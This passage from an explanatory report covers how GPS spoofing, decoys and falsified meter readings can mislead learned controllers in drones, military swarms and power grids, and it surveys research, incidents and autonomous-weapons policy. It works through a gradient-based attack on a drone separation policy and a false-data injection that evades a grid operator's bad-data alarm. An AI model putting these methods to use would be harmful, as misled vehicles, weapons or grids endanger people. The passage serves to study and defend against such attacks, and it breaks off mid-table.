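The readings were genuine and correctly showed that the signals were dark. The failure came from having cars ask staff for help as a precaution, which works when they need help at different times. If each of 1,000 cars asks once an hour and each request takes a member of staff 30 seconds, about eight people can handle the work. If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, the fleet needs 100 people, and with fewer the queue keeps growing. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal the problem.

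Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also gives the whole fleet another shared input. A false report of a power cut could reach every car at once, though each car's cameras would still show whether the signal ahead was lit.

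## Civil drones and aircraft that rely on broadcast positions

A robotaxi can check a false report against its own cameras, but a small delivery drone may have much less to check against. In many proposed designs, each drone finds its position by satellite, broadcasts it by radio and uses the positions other drones broadcast to keep clear of them. A false satellite signal can therefore corrupt both a drone's own position and the position its neighbours receive. Researchers have trained policies to keep drones apart under such conditions, but only in simulation. The delivery companies that share airspace in 2026 do so by exchanging flight plans. Most of the evidence on real interference comes from airliners.

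### How one false signal reaches several drones

A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. GPS is the American system, and aviation documents use GNSS for all such systems. The signals are extremely weak when they arrive. A transmitter can drown them out, which is jamming, or imitate them, which is spoofing. A jammed receiver loses its position or becomes less accurate, while a spoofed one calculates a wrong position that may look normal.

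In the United States, a rule called Remote ID requires most drones to broadcast their identity, position and speed. The rule is meant to let the authorities identify drones, but researchers have proposed using these broadcasts to keep drones apart. Most airliners broadcast similar data to controllers and other aircraft through a system called ADS-B.

If a false signal makes a drone appear to be 60 metres east of its true position, the drone steers west until it appears to be back on its route. It is then 60 metres off course but broadcasts that it is on course. Every drone in range receives this false position, including those whose own receivers work perfectly. If the signal shifted every drone's position by the same amount, the distances between them would still be correct, although the whole group would be off its route. Drones risk colliding with each other when their errors differ, for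 instance because only one of them is within range of the transmitter.

Someone could also broadcast the position of a drone that does not exist, as with the imaginary vehicles at the Cologne junction. A better satellite receiver would not prevent this.

False positions can also mislead a drone that flies alone. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (Jung, Hong and Yoon, 2025) describes simulations in which false positions disrupted a learned obstacle-avoidance policy, even when the errors were small enough for the autopilot to accept.

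### A policy that adjusts speed

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of a learned team under spoofing. It simulates drones modelled on Amazon's MK30 flying along two routes of about 10 km, which cross and later merge. Each drone stays on its route and can only change its speed. All the drones run the same policy, which once a second lowers the drone's speed by 2.57 m/s (five knots), raises it by the same amount or leaves it unchanged. The reward falls when two drones come within 500 metres of each other, with a much larger penalty within 100 metres.

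The policy's input is a matrix whose top row describes the drone itself and whose other rows describe up to five neighbours. Each row gives two position coordinates, heading, speed, distance to the destination and the last action. Every row depends on satellite positioning, so interference can corrupt the whole matrix at once.

At each step, the drone receives a false matrix Ξ with probability R, and the true one otherwise. A second matrix, κ, limits how far each number in Ξ can differ from the true value. The limits are 60 metres for each position coordinate, 2 m/s for speed and 5 degrees for heading.

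To find the most harmful Ξ, the attack uses the critic's estimate of future reward, V. A search through all the possible false matrices would be slow, so the paper treats V as a straight slope around the true state. The gradient ∇V shows whether raising each number would raise or lower the estimate. The attack then moves every number as far as its limit allows, in the direction that lowers V:

Ξ = S − κ ⊙ sign(∇V(S))

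The symbol ⊙ means each limit multiplies the sign in the same position in the matrix. One gradient calculation is enough for all 36 numbers.

In this example, two drones fly the same route at 20 m/s, with the leader 250 metres ahead. The slopes in this table are invented.

| Number the rear drone receives | True value | Slope of V | Limit | False value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own position along the route | 0 m | −0.002 per m | 60 m | 60 m |
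| The leader's position | 250 m | +0.002 per m | 60 m | 190 m |
| Its own speed | 20 m/s | −0.04 per m/s | 2 m/s | 22 m/s |
| The leader's speed | 20 m/s | +0.04 per m/s | 2 m/s | 18 m/s |

The predicted fall in V is 60 × 0.002 + 60 × 0.002 + 2 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.04, or 0.40. The actual gap is a steady 250 metres, but the data the rear drone receives show a gap of 130 metres closing at 4 m/s, which would leave 7.5 seconds before the two came within 100 metres. The rear drone will probably brake. Braking would do little harm on an empty route, but in dense traffic it could bring the drone too close to the one behind.

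The straight-line approximation is most accurate for small errors. Zongo and colleagues prove that it is off by at most (L/2)‖κ‖², where L limits how quickly the slope of V can change, so doubling the allowed errors could make it four times as inaccurate. They add that the slope of their own network changes abruptly in places, where only a weaker guarantee applies.

### Training against the false picture

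The researchers first trained a policy on accurate readings, then froze copies of the policy and its critic. They trained a second policy on a mixture of accurate and false readings, using the frozen critic to generate the false ones. A later section covers this kind of robust training in general.

The second policy had two extra penalties, one for acting differently on the true and false versions of the same situation and one for departing from the frozen policy on accurate readings. Both were necessary. With only the first, the drones had many near misses even when every reading was true, and with only the second, safety deteriorated sharply once more than about half of the readings were false.

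The paper also proves a limit on how much expected reward the false readings can cost:

expected loss ≤ (γR/(1 − γ)) · Q · √(2B)

Q is the largest possible size of the expected future reward. B measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between true and false readings, and is zero if they do not differ. The limit grows in proportion to R, so twice as many false readings can at most double it.

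This guarantee is useful only if B is very small. The study uses γ = 0.99, so γ/(1 − γ) is 99, and at R = 0.35 the limit is about 35 × Q × √(2B). Rewards in the study are never positive, so the loss could not exceed Q in any case, and the formula adds information only if B is below about 0.0004. False readings would then shift the policy's action probabilities by no more than about 1.4 percentage points on average. The paper reports no measured value of B, and the limit applies to reward rather than to the number of near misses, so the evidence for safety comes from the simulation.

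### What the simulation found

Averaging over 100 simulated runs, Zongo and colleagues report "near-zero collision rates" with up to 35% of readings corrupted. They count a collision when two drones come within 100 metres of each other, which aviation calls a near mid-air collision.

The comparison policy had the same normal training but no practice with false readings. It also kept near misses close to zero until about 25% of readings were false, so robust training raised the point of failure by only about ten percentage points. The benefit was larger under heavy corruption. With 95% of readings false, the ordinary policy had about 18 near misses per run and the robust one had about 5. The researchers did not compare their method with other forms of robust training.

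The 35% figure also depends on how the false readings arrive. In the simulation, each step is true or false independently of the last. At R = 0.35, the chance of five false readings in a row is only about 0.5%, so an accurate reading soon corrects most mistakes. A real spoofer, however, may control a receiver for minutes. At R = 0.95, the chance of five false readings in a row is 77%, so the result there, about 5 near misses, is a better guide to sustained spoofing than the 35% figure. That result may still be too favourable, because a real attacker can move a position slowly and consistently in one direction. Zongo and colleagues say that their model does not cover this, and they expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink as an attack becomes more persistent.

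The definition of the worst case is also weak. The formula finds the false picture with the lowest value of V, which is the one that looks most dangerous, but that picture does not necessarily lead to the most dangerous action. If two drones are on a collision course, an attacker would do more harm by making them appear far apart, so that neither slows down. The formula never produces this reassuring picture, and the paper describes no test against it.

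The 60-metre limit is based on the errors that GPS receivers make in cities, where signals bounce off buildings, but spoofing can produce much larger errors. The traffic is also simple. New drones enter each route at least 30 seconds apart, or 600 metres at cruising speed, and they cannot turn or climb to avoid one another. Broadcasts always arrive on time, and the attacker can shift the reported positions of real neighbouring drones but cannot add fake ones.

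Robust training against one kind of false reading can make a policy worse under another. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) reports simulations of a single drone avoiding moving obstacles under spoofing that was not in its training. The best existing robust policy completed 20% to 24% of its missions, fewer than a policy with no robust training. The paper's new method, which exposes the policy to gradually stronger attacks, completed 99% to 100%. This is an impressive result for one drone, but the study did not test how errors spread through a team.

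### How delivery drones keep apart in 2026

Wing and Flytrex, two drone delivery companies that share airspace near Dallas, use software that shares each drone's intended path and automatically adjusts plans that would conflict (McNabb, 2026, *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*). The software follows an industry standard, ASTM F3548-21. By Flytrex's own count, the two companies made about 8,000 deliveries in the shared areas in January and February 2026 with no conflicts, but the figure comes without measured distances between drones.

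McNabb's account does not suggest that a learned policy makes these adjustments. Zipline, another large delivery company, received approval in 2024 to share Dallas airspace with Wing through a similar exchange of plans. Public sources are less clear about how Zipline's drones avoid one another in the air. Any of these companies could use learned software on board without announcing it, but there is no public evidence that their fleets use separation policies learned as a team.

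Such planning already operates on a large scale. CANSO, the association of air traffic service providers, reports that drone traffic management supported 500,000 flights in the United States in the first five months of 2026. A drone needs to know its position to follow its plan, so false satellite signals could lead it off its reserved path without changing the plan. It could still report that it was on the path, and software that checked only the reported position would raise no alarm.

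Planning before take-off can work as intended and still leave conflicts to resolve in flight, according to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace. Commercial UAV News describes the low-altitude model of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a layer of planning before take-off and a layer of coordination in the air, both of which depend on aircraft sharing their positions electronically. Learned separation would belong in the second layer. *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges*, from Aviation Week, reports that Wing and the helicopter maker Robinson disagree about how much each layer should do.

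Some suppliers reject machine learning for this task. *As Drone Traffic Grows, Skypuzzler Makes the Case Against AI* (Magill, 2026) reports that the Danish company Skypuzzler argues for mathematical algorithms instead of AI. Skypuzzler sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Engineers can usually analyse a fixed algorithm more completely than a neural network, but either can steer two drones into each other if it receives false positions.

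### Jamming and spoofing of airliners

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded 67% more jamming events and 193% more spoofing incidents in 2025 than in 2023. Reporting habits may explain part of the difference between the two increases. Guidance from EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, lets airlines leave out jamming that had no effect on safety but asks them to report all spoofing.

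Other figures combine the two. IATA data in The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025) show an estimated 59 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022. Most of that increase came before 2025, since a risk assessment by IATA (2026) found the 2025 rate only slightly higher than the 2024 rate. Interference is much worse in some regions. Sweden and five neighbouring countries counted nearly 123,000 disrupted flights from January to April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025). In April, interference affected more than 27% of flights in the region.

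CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026) explains that most spoofing comes from states in or near conflict zones and is not aimed at airliners. According to the guide, spoofing is harder to handle than jamming because aircraft systems generally detect jamming and often alert the crew, but do not automatically detect spoofing. In April 2024, an airliner cleared to land was flying at 1,800 feet in clear weather when its ground-proximity system gave a false warning. The crew climbed to 6,500 feet without clearance, although the published procedure for an abandoned landing stopped at 2,000, and there happened to be no aircraft above.

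This incident shows how a false position can defeat a safety device, although it involved no learned policy. The terrain warning is meant to protect an aircraft when its crew makes a mistake, but it created a hazard because it used the same satellite position as other systems on board. Pilots who receive repeated false warnings can also learn to ignore real ones.

Crews cope by checking their position against ground radio beacons and the aircraft's inertial sensors, which track its movements without outside signals. They can also ask controllers to guide them by radar. Airliners also have a collision-avoidance system that can measure the distance to another aircraft by timing its radio replies, without using either aircraft's satellite position. Careen, in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, argues for keeping the ground beacons until equally robust alternatives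 exist.

Spoofing can change an aircraft's clock, and ground systems may reject text messages with the wrong time. Controllers may then have to switch to voice and leave more space between aircraft. The extra spacing can prevent nearby aircraft from using their best altitudes. These effects can last after the aircraft has left the spoofed area, since some systems do not fully recover in flight.

ADS-B broadcasts can help reveal interference as well as spread its effects. Each message includes a rating, from 0 to 11, of how certain the aircraft's position is. EASA looks for areas where several aircraft drop from good ratings to below 7, which suggests jamming. To detect spoofing, it looks for jumps between positions that would require an impossible speed, but this test would miss a slow, plausible drift.

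These checks do not yet give crews an early warning. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) stated in February that real-time monitoring tools were unavailable and crew training varied. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the US FAA had not finished its risk assessments for spoofing and jamming and had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time.

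Small drones lack several of the safeguards that airliners have. They have no crew on board to notice that the runway is not where it should be, and they often fly too low for radar to track them. Cameras and inertial sensors could provide an independent check, but the policy that Zongo and colleagues tested did not use them.

### What approval would require

Part 108, the main US rule for routine long-range drone flights, is unfinished. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA has a legal deadline of 7 December 2026 to issue it, and that a White House office was still reviewing the text on 3 December. The proposed version would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones, except around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA is also considering compulsory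 planning between drones over populated areas. Both measures would make safety depend more on accurate positions, whether or not the drones use learned policies.

Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have published approval criteria specifically for separation policies that a team learned by trial and error. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covered software that learns from sets of examples and left reinforcement learning to a later edition. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety distinguishes software that stops learning before approval from software that keeps learning in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses. The policy by Zongo and colleagues would be the easier kind to assess, because it doesn't change after training.

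An applicant would still need far more evidence than the simulation provides. Even if a policy had no near misses in 100 runs, its true rate could be as high as about 3% per run, at the 95% confidence level. To show a rate below one in a million, the applicant would need about three million runs without a near miss, in a simulator that accurately represented real traffic and spoofing. The applicant could instead rely less on the policy by adding an independent safety layer that can detect a nearby drone without using its broadcast.

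## Military drone swarms

Armies and delivery companies both want one person to manage many drones at once. A delivery drone may never receive a false satellite signal, but military operators have to expect jamming, spoofing and decoys because an opponent is trying to stop their drones. Military drones may also be armed, so a misled swarm could attack the wrong people, or its own side, after its operator has lost contact with it.

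No defence ministry appears to have described a fielded swarm whose drones learned to act as a team. Publicly described swarms mostly combine ordinary autopilots, planning software, learned image recognition and a person who sets the task. The experiments on learned teams therefore apply to them only in part.

### Which functions are learned

A swarm's software has five main functions:

- **Navigation.** An autopilot flies each drone to a chosen point using satellite positioning and inertial sensors. A camera can help by matching the ground below to a stored map.
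- **Formation.** Fixed rules or an optimiser usually keep the drones apart, based on the positions that they report to one another.
- **Division of tasks.** Planning software decides which drone searches, relays messages or attacks, for example by comparing distances, batteries and equipment.
- **Target recognition.** A neural network trained on labelled images picks out vehicles or people. This is the function that developers most often leave to machine learning.
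- **The decision to strike.** Most published descriptions leave this to a person.

Policies that learned by trial and error have flown real combat aircraft, but only one at a time. In 2023 the US research agency DARPA tested them in mock dogfights on the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested Centaur, an agent made by the German company Helsing, in a Gripen E fighter. According to the companies, Centaur flew the aircraft through simulated long-range combat and signalled to the pilot when to fire.

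### Swarms in service and on trial

In January 2025, Sweden announced a drone swarm meant to let one soldier control up to 100 small drones, according to Jennings in *Sweden to field fast-tracked ‘swarming drone' capability, says defence minister*. Saab helped to write the control software but did not supply the drones. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*, describes a demonstration video with ten quadcopters and reports that, according to Saab, an operator can assign tasks from a mobile phone.

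Sweden's defence minister told reporters that the drones "divide the tasks among themselves", according to Aviation Week. Public descriptions do not make clear whether they do this through a learned policy or a simple rule, such as sending the nearest suitable drone. The announced role is reconnaissance, though Brussels Signal's *Sweden to test ‘drone swarm’ as country bolsters NATO defence* (2025) adds that the drones could apparently strike if armed. The system's claimed resistance to electronic warfare had not been publicly tested at the time, and heise online's *Military drone swarm technology from Saab* noted that the system's readiness in real conditions still needed checking.

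Norway's army has received its first swarm drones, according to *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, published by the country's defence research institute, FFI. The drones' software first flew in 2020, and operational personnel tested it in 2024. Its developers intend it to run on many types of drone, which is convenient but means that any weakness in it would affect all of them.

The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a recent competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*), but the size of the purchase does not show that they can operate as a swarm, since each drone could still need its own pilot. The coordinating software is further behind. The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a project launched in January 2026, is meant to let one operator command a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. As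 of November, the Pentagon had not announced results, according to a statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms*, 2026).

The US Air Force is also seeking AI-controlled swarms to guard its bases, Peck (2026) reports in *US Air Force seeks ‘rapidly deployable’ drone swarms for base security*. A planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. An internal memo sets 1 October 2027 as the deadline for the command's initial capability, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

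The best-documented combat use of drone swarms is in Ukraine. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the local company Swarmer more than 100 times. A typical group had one reconnaissance drone and two that carried bombs, though some groups had as many as eight drones. Soldiers set the target, and the drones worked out among themselves when each would strike. It is unclear from public accounts whether the software had learned to coordinate the drones this way.

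Evidence on China comes mainly from state media and trade shows. State media describe a system called Atlas, in which one vehicle launches 48 drones and a command vehicle can control 96. In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed work by the National University of Defense Technology in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. According to the broadcast, the drones were trained in simulation and real flights and negotiate tasks with one another. Of these public claims, this one comes closest to describing a team that learned to cooperate, but it lacks the technical detail needed to check it.

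| Function | Sweden (Saab software) | Ukraine (Swarmer software) | China (university demonstration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Automatic, method not public | Automatic, method not public | Automatic, said to cope with jamming |
| Formation | Automatic, method not public | Automatic, method not public | Automatic, method not public |
| Division of tasks | Operator sets tasks, drones divide them | Drones agree when each strikes | Drones negotiate, possibly using a learned policy |
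| Target recognition | AI analyses images, extent not public | Not public | Not public |
| Decision to strike | Reconnaissance role announced | Soldiers set the target, drones time the attack | Not public |

### Interference in recent wars

Jamming and spoofing have already stopped drones in large numbers. Researchers at RUSI estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, partly because of Russian electronic warfare. Ukraine has used the same methods against Russian drones. Its air force counted 188 on one night in November 2024. It shot down 76 and lost track of 95, probably because of electronic interference, and five more flew towards Belarus. The 95 may include unarmed decoys that ran out of fuel, so the figure may overstate the effect of interference.

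Decoys can fool a drone even when its positioning and radio link work. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine's wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles after Russian drones spotted the copies and passed on their locations. A decoy is a real object rather than a false reading, but it can mislead every drone that sees it, as can the camouflage that Lu and colleagues studied.

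Jamming can also cut a drone off from its operator, so the designer has to decide in advance what the drone will do if that happens. If it lands or flies home, the jamming has stopped its mission. If it continues towards a target a person has already chosen, nobody can call it off if a civilian car arrives. If it may choose a new target, its recognition software makes the final decision, probably while someone is trying to deceive it. Some drones in Ukraine avoid the problem by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but this would work poorly for a large swarm because each drone would need its own cable.

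A false identification and missing communications links can combine to cause a fatal accident, even without an attacker. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications equipment to get a wider view of the air traffic. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

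In a swarm that tells friend from enemy by reported position, one false position report could make a friendly vehicle look hostile to every drone that receives it. An opponent might also capture a drone, take control of it and send it back to the group. In a laboratory test by Li, Guo and colleagues, one robot similarly lured another away from its team.

### Does a swarm tolerate losses?

Supporters argue that a swarm can carry on when some of its drones fail, but this holds only if the failures are independent. If an operator sends 20 drones, each with an independent 50% chance of being lost, at least five will arrive 99.4% of the time. If the mission needs only five, it will rarely fail for lack of drones, whereas a single drone with the same odds would fail on half its missions.

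If a decoy fools the recognition network that all 20 drones in a swarm share, the spare drones increase the harm because they attack the wrong object too. They also make the misled swarm harder to stop.

Drones running copies of one network can all misclassify the same decoy, so having them vote on what they see may not help. A different kind of sensor is a better check. For example, a heat camera might show that a wooden launcher has no warm engine. Saab says the drones in its swarm carry varying sensors, which would allow such comparisons, but they are useful only if the software makes them before it acts.

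### Does onboard vision remove the weakness?

Cameras reduce a drone's dependence on radio. In one common method, a pilot selects a target on the screen and the drone's software follows it in the image for the last part of the flight, so jamming the pilot's link no longer stops the attack. Kateryna Bondar, at the US think tank CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her estimate does not come from a controlled trial and concerns individual drones more than swarms, but such a large improvement would explain why both Ukraine and Russia want the technology.

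Cameras can also keep a swarm together without satellite navigation. In 2022, researchers at Zhejiang University in China flew ten palm-sized drones that navigated a bamboo forest using only onboard cameras and computers. The drones calculated their paths with an optimiser instead of a learned policy, and they still shared those paths with one another by radio.

A drone that navigates by comparing camera images with a map depends on the map's accuracy. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target by itself but relied on a map drawn by a person. If a whole swarm carried the same map, one mistake in it could mislead every drone, even if no one transmitted a false signal. Snow, smoke and darkness can also hide the features a camera needs.

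Onboard vision protects well against an opponent who has only a transmitter, but much less well against one who builds convincing decoys or corrupts the data loaded before take-off.

### Human judgement under the US directive

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

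The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve every strike. In 2021 a US colonel who worked on defences against drones said that the policy required a human in the decision, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong". The department has more recently said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That statement describes the department's practice, which it could change without changing the directive.

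The rules are stricter for a semi-autonomous weapon, which may attack only targets that an operator has selected and must not choose new ones if it loses contact. However, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts their use. A commander under pressure could find it easier to relax that restriction than to add a capability the weapon lacks.

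The directive's testing standard is demanding on paper. Developers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who take practical countermeasures, which should include false positions and decoys. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the expected countermeasures requires a new review.

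Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the Pentagon's review policy works. Up to March 2019, no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review, according to a Pentagon statement quoted by DefenseScoop (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the current version of the policy for still allowing waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. Congress has since required the department to report and explain any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. But in May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff by about half, which is likely to make testing against a capable opponent harder.

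The policy is also under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued on 5 June 2026, ordered an updated directive by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. The 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law.

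Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risk of a rushed update. He warned that an opponent might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied soldiers or civilians so that the host country would restrict American access to its bases. Because the attacker's aim in this scenario is political, a single wrong strike could be enough.

Human approval helps only if the reviewer has time and a source of information that the attacker has not corrupted. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Earlier that year, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek wrote in November 2026 that press reports citing US officials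 blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by then, and Palantir, whose Maven targeting system the US military used in the campaign, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. A reviewer who checks a target against the same outdated record that produced it is likely to approve it, although the Minab case did not involve a learned swarm or a known deception.

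Other governments use similarly open wording. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Under such wording, a person could approve each strike, or could approve only an area and a time limit and allow the drones to choose and strike targets within those limits.

### The United Nations talks

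International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Instead, they asked a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

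The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the compromise and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

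Under the experts' guiding principles from 2019, states should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing when they develop such weapons. The principles are not binding and set no standard for testing, so each country decides for itself how much deception a swarm must withstand before it may carry weapons.

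## Power grids and the control of voltage and congestion

Researchers have proposed learned controllers for two main tasks on the power grid: keeping voltage within limits and relieving overloaded lines. The voltage task suits a team of agents, but most published designs for relieving overloaded lines use one agent for the whole grid. Grid data can be attacked, as can the sensors on military drones, because electricity companies collect readings from thousands of meters over communication networks that attackers have entered before.

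### A team of solar inverters

Electrical equipment works properly only near its design voltage. Grid rules usually allow a deviation of 5%, which on a 230-volt supply means 218.5 to 241.5 volts. Rooftop solar panels can raise the voltage above this range at midday by sending surplus power back along the line, and heavy evening demand can drop it below.

The inverter that connects solar panels to the grid can raise the voltage nearby by injecting *reactive power* and lower it by absorbing reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth between sources and equipment without doing useful work.

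Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, published a simulator in which each inverter is an agent. The agent's action is a number a, which sets the inverter's reactive power q:

q = a√(s² − p²)

Here s is the inverter's capacity and p is the active (useful) power it is producing. The inverter injects reactive power when a is positive and absorbs it when a is negative. An inverter with a capacity of 5 units that is producing 4 can inject or absorb at most 3 units of reactive power, since √(25 − 16) = 3. At full output it can do neither, so the agents have the least influence when the sun is strongest.

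Each agent receives the demand and voltage at every connection point in its region, the region's solar output, and the reactive power of each of the region's inverters at the previous step. The agents share one reward, which falls as voltages deviate from their target and as the inverters use more reactive power.

Multiple agents suit this task because the voltage at one house depends on the power flowing at every other house, though the effect fades with distance. A central optimiser could set every inverter, but it needs an accurate model of the grid and may be too slow when clouds pass over. The usual local rule, droop control, sets each inverter's reactive power using only the voltage at its own connection point. Trained agents could in principle react as quickly while taking account of one another. Wang and colleagues chose voltage control partly because a failure does less damage than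 in other grid tasks. Their three scenarios have between 6 and 38 agents.

The design creates a shared source of error because the network owner collects the readings in each region and sends the full set to every agent there. One false voltage reading would therefore reach all of them.

### Rerouting power around an overloaded line

Power divides among all the available lines according to their electrical properties, so an operator cannot send it down a chosen line. Sometimes one line carries more than it safely can. If the overload lasts, protective equipment disconnects the line. Its power then moves to other lines, which may overload in turn, and a series of these disconnections can end in a blackout.

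Operators can tell some power stations to produce more and others less, or cut renewable output, but both cost money. They can also change the grid's topology by switching lines off or connecting them differently inside a substation, which Mussi and colleagues call a highly effective way to avoid the costlier measures. However, there are too many possible arrangements to check in the minutes available. A substation with six lines, each of which can connect to either of two busbars (metal bars that join lines together), has 32 distinct arrangements, and ten such substations together have about 10¹⁵. A trained neural network can suggest a good arrangement almost at once.

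### False readings that agree with one another

Operators have always had to cope with faulty meters. Their software includes a *state estimator*, which calculates the state of the grid that best fits all the readings together. In the simplest, linear version,

z = Hx + e

where z lists the readings, x is the unknown state, e is ordinary measurement error and the matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state. If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate is x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz. The *residual*, z − Hx̂, is the gap between the actual readings and those that the estimate implies. A large residual triggers an alarm for bad data.

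In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter described how an attacker could get past this check. Suppose the attacker adds a vector a to the readings, and a = Hc for some vector c. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, because (HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀHc = c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. The estimate is now wrong by c, but the alarm is no more likely to sound than without the attack. This is *false data injection* in the strict sense, although many papers use the term for any falsified measurement.

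Suppose two lines, A and B, supply a town. Each line has a meter, and a third meter measures the total, so the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Line A carries 70 MW, above its limit of 60 MW, and line B carries 30 MW.

| Readings | Line A | Line B | Total | Residual at each meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| Line A lowered by 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 6.7 above or below |
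| Line A lowered by 20, line B raised by 20 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

After the change in the second row, the three numbers do not add up. In the last row, the attacker uses c = (−20, 20), which gives Hc = (−20, 20, 0). The numbers now add up, and the operator's screen no longer shows the overload.

This attacker needs access to two meters and must know how the readings relate. If the operator can guarantee any two of the three readings, this form of attack is impossible, because two genuine readings determine the state. Large grids usually use a nonlinear estimator, for which the condition holds only approximately, and an attacker needs more accurate knowledge of the grid to stay below the alarm threshold.

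Studies of learned controllers rarely apply this condition. Most limit each change to 5% or 10% and assume it will go unnoticed. But changing each reading separately would usually make the readings inconsistent with each other, so a state estimator might reject some of the attacks in the experiments below. A controller that takes its readings straight from the meters would not have that protection.

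### Are learned controllers easier to mislead than conventional ones?

In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) compared two learned controllers with a conventional one that plans ahead using a simplified model of the grid. Each controller worked alone, setting the output of generators and batteries on a standard test grid with 39 connection points. The attacker in the study could query the controller and alter its readings by about 5%.

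The average penalty rose from 1.41 to 2.44 for the conventional controller, from 1.42 to 8.21 for one learned controller, and from 2.91 to 15.44 for the other. In a smaller simulation, false readings led a learned controller to charge a battery during peak demand, which overloaded a line for more than 8 hours in a day.

Shereen, Kazari and Dán, in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, found the reverse. They simulated a microgrid, a small network that can run on its own, with four generators and a learned voltage controller at each. The attacker, also a learned policy, could change every voltage reading by up to 10%. The table shows how far the actual voltages moved from their proper value.

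| Controller | Attack trained against this controller | Most harmful attack trained against any controller |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, exchanges data with neighbours | 16.6% | 16.9% |
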